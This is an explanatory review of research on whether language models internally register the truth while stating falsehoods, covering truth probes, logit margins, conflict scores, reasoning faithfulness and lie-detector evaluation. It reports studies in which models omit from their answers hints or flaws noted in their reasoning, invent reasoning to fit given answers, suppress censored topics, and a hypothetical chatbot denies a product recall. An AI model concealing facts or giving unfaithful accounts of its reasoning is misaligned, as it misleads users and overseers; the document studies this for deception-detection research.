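# Do language models show measurable internal conflict when they give an answer they have reason to think false?

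## What would count as internal conflict in a language model

Some of the answers language models give are false. Many of these are plain mistakes, but others come from models that readily give the correct answer in different circumstances and switch to a false one when an instruction, a trained habit or some other pressure favors it. Researchers can inspect a model's internal activity while it answers, so they can look for something inside the model that still indicates the true answer while the text gives the false one. "Internal conflict" is a natural name for this, but it covers several different things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for another.

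Suppose a shop instructs its chatbot never to admit that a certain heater has been recalled, but the chatbot can read the recall notice. A customer asks whether there is a recall, and the chatbot answers no. Calling this internal conflict means making three claims: the model concluded that the answer was yes, it registered that it was not allowed to say yes, and it said no because of that rule. The first claim can be true without the second, and the second without the third, so each needs its own evidence.

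The claim that the model reached the conclusion is the easiest to support here, because the recall notice appears plainly in the preceding text. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) calls a statement a "knowing falsehood" if the model believes it to be false. The paper accepts clear evidence in the preceding text as one sign of belief. Without such evidence, it relies on what the model answers once the pressure is gone, or on whether the model could have done well in training without learning the fact.

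It is harder to tell whether a model has registered the prohibition, because it can respond to a clash without mentioning it. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) gave models instructions to adopt two incompatible personas. When asked whether the two were compatible, models called them incompatible in 33% of responses and mentioned some tension in another 63%. In ordinary task answers, only 7% stated the incompatibility and half mentioned no tension. The models were evidently able to recognise the problem, but it is less clear whether they did so during the task, since a direct question about compatibility may itself prompt the recognition. Ideally, one would find a prohibition signal, meaning internal activity that marks an answer or topic as not allowed, at the time of the answer.

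The word "because" also requires evidence of causation. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) imagines a program that flips two coins. One coin decides whether it announces that it will trade on inside information, and the other decides whether it announces that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time the output reads like a plan to deceive, even though neither coin affects the other. To show causation in the heater example, someone would have to remove the instruction, leave everything else unchanged and see the answer change to Yes. Seeing the same change after suppressing the prohibition signal inside the model would be better evidence.

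### How a model gets from text to an answer

Large language models are mostly transformers, the standard design according to Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2025). The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these lists, each layer using information from earlier in the text. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Most of its numbers mean nothing on their own; information such as whether a sentence is true tends to be spread over many of them.

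After the final layer, the model converts the last hidden state into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then rescales the scores into probabilities that add up to one. In an example from a Stanford lecture (2025), the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of "So long and thanks for all", even "aardvark", and the program chooses "the". The program adds this token to the text, and the model repeats the calculation.

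For a question with two possible answers, the relevant quantity is the logit margin, the score of one answer word minus the score of the other. If Yes and No are the only candidates and *m* is the score of Yes minus the score of No, the probability of Yes is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). A margin of zero gives a probability of 0.5, and a margin of about −3.9 gives 0.02.

The model scores the possible tokens, and one is then chosen in a separate step. Some systems always choose the token with the highest score, while others sample at random in proportion to the probabilities. With random sampling, a model that gives the true answer a much higher probability will still occasionally produce the false one, and Shkolnikov warns against treating this as evidence of a preference. A single false answer is therefore weak evidence of what the model prefers, and the scores behind it are better evidence.

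Many models also write reasoning text, which users may not see, before the stated answer. They generate it token by token, just as they generate the answer, and it becomes part of the input for everything that follows, so it can shape the answer. But the reasoning text is still output, and it may not accurately describe the computation in the hidden states.

Researchers train probes to read the hidden states more directly. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability, such as the probability that a statement is true. Researchers fit the weights on labeled examples and then test the probe on new ones.

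Researchers usually report a probe's success as an AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from its premises. Half of the conclusions did, but the model answered YES every time, so its answers did not distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones. A linear probe on the model's hidden states reached an AUC of 0.96 on logical structures that were absent from the probe's training data.

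A probe can show that a model's hidden states contain information, but not whether the model uses it. Testing that requires an intervention, most commonly steering, which means adding a direction to the hidden states, or removing one, and observing the output. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) did this with questions on which two supplied documents disagreed. In a model with 0.8 billion parameters, they found a direction whose sign tracked which document the answer followed, and steering along it changed the choice. Whether the model told the user about the disagreement depended on a different, weaker signal in later layers, which responded only partly to steering. In this small model at least, choosing between the documents and disclosing that they disagree seem to be separate processes, which is one more reason to treat the steps of the claim separately.

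### Gap, competition and distress

The simplest thing people might mean by conflict is a gap between the answer that some measure reads from inside the model and the answer the model states. The YES-saying model has a large gap. A gap by itself doesn't imply that the two answers compete, just as a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees in a cold room can be wrong without anything inside it competing to set the reading.

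Competition is a stronger notion. It requires two incompatible answers to be active inside the model at the same moment, and psychology offers a way to measure it. In the Stroop task people see a colour word in ink of another colour, such as "red" in green ink, and have to name the ink. They are slower than when word and ink agree, because reading is so automatic that it gets in the way. Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001), in *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, proposed that the brain monitors for clashes of this kind and responds by tightening its control over attention. (Whether the brain region they had in mind really detects conflict, or something like the likelihood of error, *The Role of Subjective Experiences in Conflict Tasks* describes as still highly debated. The measure does not depend on the outcome.)

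To simulate the idea in small neural networks, Botvinick and colleagues needed a number for conflict. They defined it as the simultaneous activation of incompatible representations, which in their networks were units that inhibit one another. From the psychologist Daniel Berlyne they took three requirements. Conflict should grow with the activation of the competitors, grow with their number, and be greatest when they are equally active. They settled on a quantity from physics-inspired network theory called Hopfield energy:

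E = −Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ wᵢⱼ

Here *a* is the activation of a unit and *w* is the weight of the connection between two units, which is negative when they inhibit each other. For two mutually inhibiting responses with a fixed connection, the formula is proportional to the product of their activations, a₁ × a₂. If only one response is active, the product is zero, however strong that activation is.

To return to the heater example with invented numbers, suppose that just before the answer a probe gives Yes, the true answer, a probability of 0.96, while the model's output gives Yes 0.02 and No 0.98. The 0.96 is a reading for one question, unlike an AUC, which describes a ranking over many. The gap is 0.96 − 0.02 = 0.94, close to the largest possible. Competition at the output is 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.02, where the maximum is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The gap is therefore large even though there is almost no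 competition at the output.

A model that is only unsure can also show maximum competition with a gap of zero, if the probe reads 0.5 and the output splits evenly between Yes and No. To score conflict in models judging moral dilemmas, *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) multiplies the disagreement between two probes by the confidence of the less confident one, so uncertainty alone gets a low score.

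The analogy with psychology is loose. Probabilities are not activations, and the two answer words in a transformer do not inhibit each other through a connection. One probability falls as the other rises only because they have to add up to one. Botvinick and colleagues also measured conflict only in the output layer, and left open whether conflict at other levels matters. It might well matter in a language model, because a conflict could be resolved before it reaches the answer probabilities. *Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) studied models that had stored inconsistent facts about the same subject, and found that the conflicts often arise and are resolved in the final layers.

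For values inside the network, however, the plain product can't always distinguish an even contest from a lopsided one. Nozari (2020), in *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?*, points out that two responses at 0.3 each have a product of 0.09, and so do a response at 0.1 and one at 0.9. Pairs of probabilities that sum to one can't produce this ambiguity, but activations can.

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, use a measure that avoids it. They copy a hidden state into a separate run of the model, on a prompt that invites it to describe whatever the state contains, and check whether a given answer turns up in the resulting text. The share of layers at which it does is that answer's dominance, φ. Their conflict score is

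c = φ₁ × φ₂ × (1 − |φ₁ − φ₂|)

and the last factor rewards closeness. Nozari's dead heat still scores 0.09, while the lopsided pair drops to 0.018.

They used this score to study a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on factual questions after a prompt asserted a false answer (for instance, that the capital of France is New York). When the prompt also included an instruction to defer to the user in case of conflict, the model adopted the false answer in 39% of low-conflict cases and 53% of high-conflict ones. When the instruction was to trust its own knowledge instead, it did so in 11% of low-conflict cases and 7% of high-conflict ones. The model thus followed the instruction about conflicts more closely when measured conflict was higher, as one would expect if it somehow tracks the conflict. This is a correlation, though, and the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. A text that discusses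 both Paris and New York would probably make both easy to decode.

Competition need not lead to a wrong answer, either. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) adapted the Stroop idea to prompts that give an ordinary word, such as "doctor", a new role. In one example, the model favoured the correct response over the distracting one by 16.78 units of log-probability in a neutral version (odds of roughly 19 million to one) and by 8.03 in the conflicting version (roughly 3,000 to one). The word's old meaning clearly weakened the model's preference for the correct response, but that response remained far more likely. The product of the two probabilities would be practically zero in both versions, so the logit margin can reveal interference that the product misses. *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (Hu, 2025) tested a model that handles images as well as text. Removing one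 group of internal features from two of its layers raised errors when word and colour clashed, but made little difference when they matched. This is better evidence than a score because it shows that activity linked to conflict affects the model's answers.

Distress-like activity is distinct from gap and competition, and a model could in principle have a wide gap and strong competition without it, or the reverse. A feature is a direction in hidden states that tends to be active for one recognisable concept, and some features correspond to panic, frustration or similar states. The question of distress comes up with answer thrashing, in which a model keeps writing an answer that it has rejected in its reasoning. But a feature for panic may be active because the text resembles writing by a panicking person, and the formulas for gap and competition contain no term for feelings. Steinmetz Yalon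 and colleagues start from a theory of consciousness, but they describe their results as functional information processing and make no claim about experience.

### What else could produce the same pattern

Suppose a model gives a false answer and a probe's output contradicts it. This could happen, or seem to happen, in at least five ways without the three-step story being true.

One explanation for a false answer is that the model doesn't know the right one, in which case it can't be suppressing it. Researchers may easily forget this because they have the answer key. Villuri and colleagues built a task in which an ant follows moves on a grid and the model has to verify the ant's final position. On long paths, the probe's AUC was only 0.58 and the logit margin's was 0.54, so the model had next to nothing to conceal. Researchers usually guard against mistaking ignorance for suppression by first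 checking that the model answers correctly when nothing discourages it. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked each question five times under a neutral prompt and discarded those where the model's answer was false.

A biased answer threshold is harder to spot because the information is present in the model. The model that answered YES 1,200 times was under no prohibition, but it favoured that word so strongly that the evidence could not change its answer. This produced a large gap without anything resembling a rejected conclusion.

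Role-play is another complication, because a model that says something false in character is probably no more conflicted than an actor speaking a false line. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a test prompt in which the model plays a secret service agent who has to reassure the President after a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that all was well and added stage directions about its posture and steady voice. It seems to have treated the prompt as a fiction exercise.

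Role-play can also make probes unreliable. When von Klinski and colleagues tested eight existing probes on models playing roles such as flat-earthers and medieval physicians, many failed to identify the falsehoods. Some tracked how likely a response was, or whether it complied with an instruction, properties that had correlated with truth in the probes' training data. This matters for the heater case, where the false answer is the one that complies with the instruction.

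A model may also repeat a common misconception it has memorised because its training data contained it many times, and Shkolnikov notes that this requires no deceitful intent. Deliberate training can have a similar effect. Smith and colleagues cite a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, and think it is more likely that such a model executes a learned response than that it wants Alice to believe something. The true answer might still be readable inside the model. To distinguish a learned reflex from a response to the prohibition, researchers can, for example, reword the prohibition or lift it halfway through, and see whether the answer depends on the prohibition's meaning or only on the trigger.

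Finally, the model's belief may have changed before it answered. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found Gemini very hard to convince otherwise. Instructing it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that the plain instruction had changed what the model took to be true, in which case "I am Qwen" was an honest error. Comparing the answer with what the model says in another conversation would not reveal this change in belief.

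Asking the model afterwards is no better. In an example of Shkolnikov's, a model secretly "chooses" a number from 1 to 10, replies only "DONE", and names the number several turns later. If every step before the last is deterministic, the model is in the same state each time the game is repeated, but random selection at the end can still make it name different numbers, so the number it names can't have been fixed when it replied "DONE". For the heater, the relevant reading is therefore the one taken in the same conversation, with the instruction in force, just before the model writes No.

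## When the written reasoning and the stated answer disagree

Reasoning text is the easiest place to look for a conflict, because it comes just before the stated answer and reading it takes no special tools. Researchers have found many mismatches between the reasoning and the answer, but they have counted different things, and most of the counts are of little use for estimating how often a model contradicts its own conclusion.

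### Hints that appear only in the reasoning

In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to a wrong option. The six kinds of hint included a professor's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given before, a grading key, and an answer key obtained without authorisation. The models chose the hinted option in 10,506 of roughly 35,000 responses. Young then searched the reasoning text and the stated answer separately for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

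| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 3,402 (32.4%) | 5,820 (55.4%) |
| Reasoning does not mention it | 48 (0.5%) | 1,236 (11.8%) |

In more than half of these cases, the models mentioned the hint in their reasoning but not in their answer, while the reverse almost never happened. The share of reasoning-only mentions ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. It also varied by hint, from 38.7% for the professor's opinion, which models tended to cite openly, to 72.2% for the supposed earlier answer.

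Young also read more than 60 of the responses, and one closely resembles the heater example. On an anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash wrote in its reasoning that the right main bronchus is wider, shorter and more vertical than the left, and that this would make A correct. It then noted that the answer key listed C, wrote "I'll go with C," and gave only the letter C as its stated answer. Other responses went further. GPT-OSS-120B wrote in its reasoning that it would leave something out ("I will not explicitly state 'D is false'"). DeepSeek-R1 reasoned in favour of option B on a question about diabetes, then defended option D in its answer with a physiological mechanism absent from its reasoning.

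Even the bronchus case doesn't establish that the model knowingly gave a wrong answer, because nothing forbade it to answer A. The answer key could have served as evidence that C was true, or as a sign that the grader wanted C. In the first case, the model would have changed its mind, like a student who trusts the key over a half-remembered anatomy lecture. "I'll go with C" fits both cases equally well.

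The 55.4% figure is an even worse measure of how often the reasoning contradicts the answer. Young's keyword search checks only whether a text mentions the hint, not which answer the reasoning favours. If a model reasons that the professor said B, agrees with the professor and answers "B", this counts as a reasoning-only mention, although the reasoning and answer agree. Young also did not require the model to answer correctly without the hint, so some of the 10,506 cases may be ordinary mistakes that happened to match the hint.

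Length also matters, because the reasoning typically ran to thousands of tokens, while many answers were a single letter, which can't contain the word "professor". GPT-OSS-120B, which often answered this way, mentioned a hint in none of its 819 answers. The keyword lists also include "source", "sequence" and "consistent", which a long text may well contain for unrelated reasons. Overall, the reasoning mentioned the hint in 87.8% of cases and the answer in 32.8%. If the two were statistically independent, reasoning-only mentions would make up 0.878 × 0.672, or about 59% of cases, slightly more than Young observed. The headline figure is therefore roughly what one would expect if long texts usually mention the hint and short ones usually don't.

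Finding contradictions requires working out which answer the reasoning supports. *TrAC* (2026) adds the words "The final answer is" to the finished reasoning and compares what the model writes next with its original answer. In the paper's illustrative example, the reasoning reaches x − 2 = 8 and the model answers 8. When prompted with the added words, it answers 10, which is what the reasoning implies. The first answer was a slip, and the model was under no rule against saying 10. Similarly, *AutoRubric* (2025) shows that models that handle both images and text sometimes reach one result in their reasoning on ordinary visual maths problems and then state another.

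How often the reasoning and the answer disagree seems to depend heavily on the task. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) audited transcripts from safety evaluations for reasoning that didn't support the answer, including reasoning too thin to have produced it. The rate was 17.0% for a DeepSeek model on one task, and zero for all three models tested on another task, which examines harmful behaviour by AI agents. The paper tentatively attributes the mismatches to the answer format, since some models appear to shorten or abandon their reasoning when the task requires a brief reply in a fixed form.

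### Politically sensitive topics

Censorship is closer to the heater example, because there is plausibly a rule against saying certain things. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to comment on 646 topics, each linked to at least one article that Chinese authorities had suppressed. For 12 topics the service returned an error or an empty reply. For the rest, the reasoning always contained at least one keyword from the prompt, but for 72 topics (11.1% of the total) the answer contained none. The affected prompts mostly concerned criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action.

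This never happened with 20 comparison topics, such as global warming and the blockage of the Suez Canal. With so few topics, there would be about a 9% chance of seeing no such case even if the true rate were also 11.1%. But the sensitive topics also scored lower on a graded version of the measure, the share of keywords carried over from the reasoning to the answer, so the difference is probably real. The difference is also harder to attribute to answers being shorter than reasoning, since that is true of both groups.

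This mismatch does not establish a conflict inside the model. The reasoning may repeat a word from the prompt without reaching any conclusion, and an answer that changes the subject isn't a false answer. Qiu and colleagues also used DeepSeek's own online service and could not tell whether the company applies a filter between the reasoning and the answer. If a separate program censored the answers, the mismatch would not be evidence of conflict in the model.

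*Steering the CensorShip* (Cyberey and Evans, 2025) worked directly with the weights of three smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1 and found that the reasoning was often missing. On 1,455 prompts to which the Chinese Communist Party would probably object, the models closed their reasoning immediately after opening it in 60%, 75% and 75% of cases. On harmless prompts and requests for harmful help, this happened at most about 5% of the time. Nearly all refusals on sensitive topics came with empty reasoning. In another 33% to 44% of responses to these prompts, the reasoning was empty but the models still answered, often in terms close to the Chinese government's position.

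Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, saw the same pattern in a DeepSeek-R1 model with 70 billion parameters. In a sample split equally between refusals and other responses, 96% of the refusals had empty reasoning. Empty reasoning also occurred in short answers to harmless questions and in longer answers that followed the official line, so only 60% of the responses with empty reasoning were refusals. Cutting the reasoning short rarely led to a refusal by itself. When Rager and colleagues did this on 100 harmless questions, the model refused three.

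A model that skips its reasoning on these topics and hardly any others must have some internal activity that distinguishes them. This activity may be a prohibition signal, but it could just as well be the trigger for a memorised reply, which is how Rager and colleagues interpret the pattern. Since there is no written reasoning for the stated answer to contradict, evidence of a conflict would have to come from elsewhere, such as lie detectors that read the hidden states.

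### Noticing a problem and leaving it out

In another kind of mismatch, a model notices that something is wrong with a request and carries it out anyway. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, gave models about 650 images, each with a request that had an unstated flaw, such as a missing object or an impossible task. One request was to find the brand of a lipstick that a web page listed as MAC in its title but Petansy in its specifications. The models had to write their thoughts and their final answer in separate marked sections, and a second model judged whether each section pointed out the flaw.

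OpenAI's GPT-4o noted the flaw in 40.9% of its reasoning texts and 17.7% of its final answers. For o3, a reasoning model from the same company, the figures were 28.0% and 13.5%. Contradictions like the one about the lipstick produced the widest gap, with GPT-4o noting them in 44.5% of reasoning texts and only 7.0% of answers. Four smaller open models had almost no gap, mainly because they rarely noted the flaw even in their reasoning. The highest rate among them was 9.5% of reasoning texts.

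This is better evidence than a keyword count because the judge looked for a specific observation that should affect the answer. Based on the two percentages, GPT-4o's reasoning contained an observation missing from its answer in at least 23% of cases. Yan and colleagues suggest that the models recognise the problem but suppress it to comply with the user.

A model told to put its thoughts in one place and its answer in another may just put its doubts under "thoughts", and the paper's own figures are consistent with this more mundane explanation. When GPT-4o could reply freely, without separate sections, it mentioned the flaw in 35.4% of its replies, twice as often as in the final answers of the two-section format. When required to ask a clarifying question first, both GPT-4o and o3 raised the flaw more than 94% of the time. This suggests that they could detect it, although being told to ask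 a question is itself a hint that something is unclear.

### Following the last line

The layout of a text can lead a model to give an answer that contradicts the reasoning in the text. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models school maths problems with worked solutions that were correct at every step but stated a wrong answer in the last line. Qwen 2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, gave that wrong answer in 63% of 500 trials and the correct answer in 28%.

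The model could often use the steps. In a related test on 200 problems, Garcia removed the last line, and the model answered 58% correctly, compared with 6% when it saw only the question. When Garcia corrupted the steps but left a correct last line, the model answered 95% correctly. It didn't matter much who had written the solution, as the model followed a wrong last line 69% of the time in solutions it had generated itself. The position of the wrong answer mattered a great deal. A model with 7 billion parameters followed a wrong answer in 59% of trials when it came at the end of the solution, but in only 2% when the same answer came before the question.

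The model may just have been repeating the most recent statement of the answer, although comparing only the steps with the stated answer would suggest that it had worked out one number and reported another. No rule forbade the correct number. Garcia leaves the mechanism open. Training to follow instructions can't be the whole cause, because a version of the 7-billion-parameter model without this training followed the wrong line even more often, in 90% of trials.

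In the bronchus case, the reasoning ended with "I'll go with C", which matched the stated answer. Any conflict came earlier in the reasoning. Garcia's result could explain why the answer agreed with the last line, but not why the model wrote that line.

The 63% figure is also weak evidence about large models. Three models with about 7 billion parameters followed the wrong line in 98% to 100% of trials, Qwen3-8B in 73%, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 in 30%, and Qwen 2.5-32B in 1%. Some of Young's models are far larger than Qwen 2.5-32B. Copying the last line is therefore a serious alternative explanation for mismatches in small models but a weak one for large models, at least on school maths.

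### Why the reasoning may not describe the computation

All of this assumes that the reasoning text records what the model worked out, which may not be true. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it accurately reflects what produced the answer. Young points out that developers usually reward open reasoning models for a correct final answer, which gives the models no direct incentive to describe accurately how they reached it.

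Written reasoning can be unfaithful by omitting what influenced the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. Young's finding that 87.8% of reasoning texts mention the hint can be consistent with this, because a text can mention the hint without crediting it for the answer, as when it mentions the professor and then credits the answer to anatomy. Young also reports that changing the classifier can shift measured faithfulness by up to 30 percentage points.

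A model can also make up reasoning to fit an answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes a study in which Anthropic traced the internal steps of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In some cases the model had been given an answer and invented a plausible argument for it, which the researchers could see from the trace but not from the text.

A model may also settle on an answer early and keep writing. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites probing research that found this happens often. If it happened in the bronchus case, the model had already settled on C when it wrote the passage in favour of A, and the apparent struggle did not affect its answer.

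Garcia found the opposite on maths problems. When Qwen 2.5-3B was interrupted partway through its own solutions and asked for the answer, it was correct 2% of the time after one step, 14% after two and 27% after three, compared with 56% for complete solutions, so it evidently did not have the answer at the start. The difference probably depends on whether the task requires written steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. A model can recall a fact about the bronchus at once, so its written reasoning deserves less trust on that kind of question than on a long calculation.

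*Position* (2026), a paper on making models more self-consistent, describes a way to test whether written reasoning is faithful. Researchers change the factors described as decisive in the reasoning, then check whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. For the bronchus question, this would mean removing the answer key from the prompt and checking whether the model answers A.

Another common test corrupts part of the reasoning and measures how much accuracy drops, but Garcia shows that this test can easily mislead. In Qwen 2.5-3B, most of the apparent importance of the last steps came from the line stating the answer. Corrupting the final third of a solution lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points when that third included the line, and by 4 points when Garcia had removed the line beforehand.

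*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) compares the text with the hidden states as both develop. Its hypothesis is that faithful and unfaithful reasoning take different paths through the model's layers. This comparison might distinguish a model that really wavered between A and C from one that had already settled on C but wrote as if it were wavering.

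## Reading the answer from inside the model

Written reasoning can be missing, and when present it may not describe what the model computed. Researchers can also look for the answer in the hidden states, which they read with a probe, and in the logit margin. Both readings are often more accurate than the stated answer. Whether that points to a conflict depends on how the researchers took the reading and what they compared it with.

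### Training a truth probe

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, followed a procedure that is still in use. They started with 6,084 sentences on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. For most topics, they took a table of facts, wrote a true sentence from one row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and made a false version by substituting a value from another row (34). They then ran each sentence through a language model and recorded the model's hidden state at the final word in five layers. Each hidden state was a list of 4,096 numbers, which they labeled true or false to match the sentence. They trained a small classifier on these lists to output a high probability for true sentences and a low one for false sentences.

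A classifier trained this way might learn to recognise features of a topic, such as chemical elements, instead of truth. Azaria and Mitchell therefore trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each topic. In the best layer, average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b, a model from Facebook, and 83% for Llama 2 7B, where guessing would give 50%. The same classifier reached only 54% on sentence representations from BERT, an older language model, so the wording of the sentences provided little information about whether they were true. Azaria and Mitchell also shuffled the labels to see how much the classifier could memorise. Its accuracy on its training data was 62.5% with random labels and 86.4% with the real ones.

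Their classifier was a small neural network, but most researchers now use a linear probe. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026), which covers 12 models, describes logistic regression as standard practice. If *h* is the hidden state, the probe computes

p(true) = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where *w* is a list of weights and *b* a constant. The constant works as a threshold, because changing it moves every probability up or down together. Training sets it to suit the labeled examples. The model's own answer gets no such adjustment, which will turn out to explain a good part of the difference between the two.

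Researchers also have to choose which layer and token to probe. Picking the layer that did best on the test questions overstates the probe's accuracy, so *LUMOS* (2026), which applies Azaria and Mitchell's method to multiple-choice questions, uses a separate set of questions to pick it. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found that the signal is strongest at the words of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". For a version of Mistral 7B answering trivia questions, moving the probe from the last token to the answer raised its AUC from 0.71 to 0.85. The best score based on output probabilities had an AUC of 0.75.

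The same probes carried over between tasks that needed similar skills, such as recalling facts, but on other kinds of task they were no better than scores based on output probabilities. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models encode several distinct notions of truth. A probe trained on trivia could therefore fail on a shop's chatbot, and a low reading there would be hard to interpret.

### Reading the answer scores directly

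The logit margin is also a linear reading of a hidden state, but it requires no training because its weights come with the model. For a Yes/No question, it equals u·h, where *h* is now the final hidden state and *u* is the model's weights for scoring "Yes" minus its weights for scoring "No". If the model picks the higher-scoring word, it answers Yes whenever the margin is above zero.

Suppose a model judges six statements. The three true ones get margins of 4.0, 3.6 and 3.2, and the three false ones get 3.3, 2.8 and 2.5. All six are positive, so the model answers Yes every time and is right half the time. Random sampling would hardly change this, since even a margin of 2.5 gives Yes a probability of 0.92. But if each true statement is paired with each false one, the true one has the higher margin in eight of the nine pairs (all but 3.2 against 3.3), so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. If an experimenter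 counts only margins above 3.0 as Yes, five of the six answers are right.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) points out that AUC does not measure calibration, meaning whether probabilities match how often things turn out true. A model can have an AUC of 0.89 and still be right only half the time, so it is misleading to compare a probe's AUC with the model's accuracy and call the difference hidden knowledge. The fair comparison is between the probe's AUC and the AUC of the margin.

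A single margin is also hard to interpret without margins for comparable questions whose answers are known. In the heater example, a margin of −3.9 looks like a firm No on its own. If the same chatbot, under the same instruction, had margins of about −7 for heaters that nobody has recalled, the recall notice would have a large effect on the scores without changing the stated answer.

### How the case for hidden knowledge developed

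Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic asked models to propose an answer and then asked them whether it was true. The probability the models gave to "True", which the researchers called P(True), helped to separate right answers from wrong ones, and larger models did better at this. The researchers also trained models to predict, without seeing a proposed answer, whether they would get a question right. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of question, though the predicted probabilities were less reliable there.

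Later that year, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find the answer without telling the probe which statements were true. They turned each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and used the fact that exactly one of them must be true. If the probe gives them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, training minimises

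[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to one, and the second penalises uncertain outputs. A probe that always outputs 0.5 and 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.25, while one that outputs 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.01.

Across five models, the stated answers were right 62.8% of the time on average, and the probe was right 71.2% of the time. When Burns and colleagues adjusted the threshold on the models' own scores so that each answer came up equally often, this alone raised accuracy to 67.2%, so slightly more than half of the probe's lead came from a biased threshold. It is also unclear whether the probe finds truth. Many other features could differ between the two statements, and *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that the most prominent one left after the method's clean-up need not be knowledge.

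One of their tests is closer to the heater case, although its context contained bad examples and no rule. They put wrongly answered questions before the real one, hoping that the model would imitate the errors. Most models did not, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's stated answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, even with the threshold adjusted. The accuracy of the probe on its hidden states rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

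Azaria and Mitchell's title refers to lying, but they offer more mundane explanations for false statements. A model writes one word at a time and cannot take a word back. "Pluto is the smallest" is a plausible opening, since Pluto used to be the smallest planet, but there are few true ways to finish the sentence. GPT-4 completed it with "dwarf planet in the solar system", which is false. A probe might well classify the finished sentence as false even though nothing in the model had represented it as false beforehand.

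A biased threshold can't fully explain the low accuracy of the model's own judgments in their experiments. OPT-6.7b favoured the word "true", but even after they corrected for this by comparing each score with the average, accuracy reached only 54%. Their probes also had a threshold problem. On 245 sentences that OPT had written itself, the probes tended to call too many sentences true, and the best layer gave 64% accuracy. Fitting a new threshold on 30% of the sentences raised accuracy on the rest to 71%.

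When a probe disagrees with a model's answer, the confidence of each matters. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, sorted such disagreements in two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three question datasets. In some, the model was confidently wrong while the probe was unsure. In others, either the probe or the model did well on questions where the other did poorly. Only confident disagreement, with the probe right and the answer wrong, resembles a model contradicting its own internal computation. Such cases were rare on two of the datasets and fairly common on the third, CREAK, but probe errors were fairly common there too.

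Liu and colleagues also point out that the probe has seen many labeled examples, while the model answers without seeing any. When they trained GPT2-XL itself on questions with correct answers, its stated answers beat the probe's by 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points on two datasets and trailed them by 1.7 points on the third.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, designed a measure that a biased threshold cannot distort. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters roughly 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a product. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct answer if it was not among them. They then paired correct answers with incorrect ones and measured a model's knowledge of the fact as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. Adding a constant to every score does not change this share.

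They calculated it with a linear probe and with several scores taken from the output, including P(True) and the probability of producing the answer. The probe did better than the best output score for every model and every type of question, by a relative average of 40% (a rise from 0.50 to 0.70, for example, is a 40% gap). The gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama, mainly because P(True) worked well for Llama.

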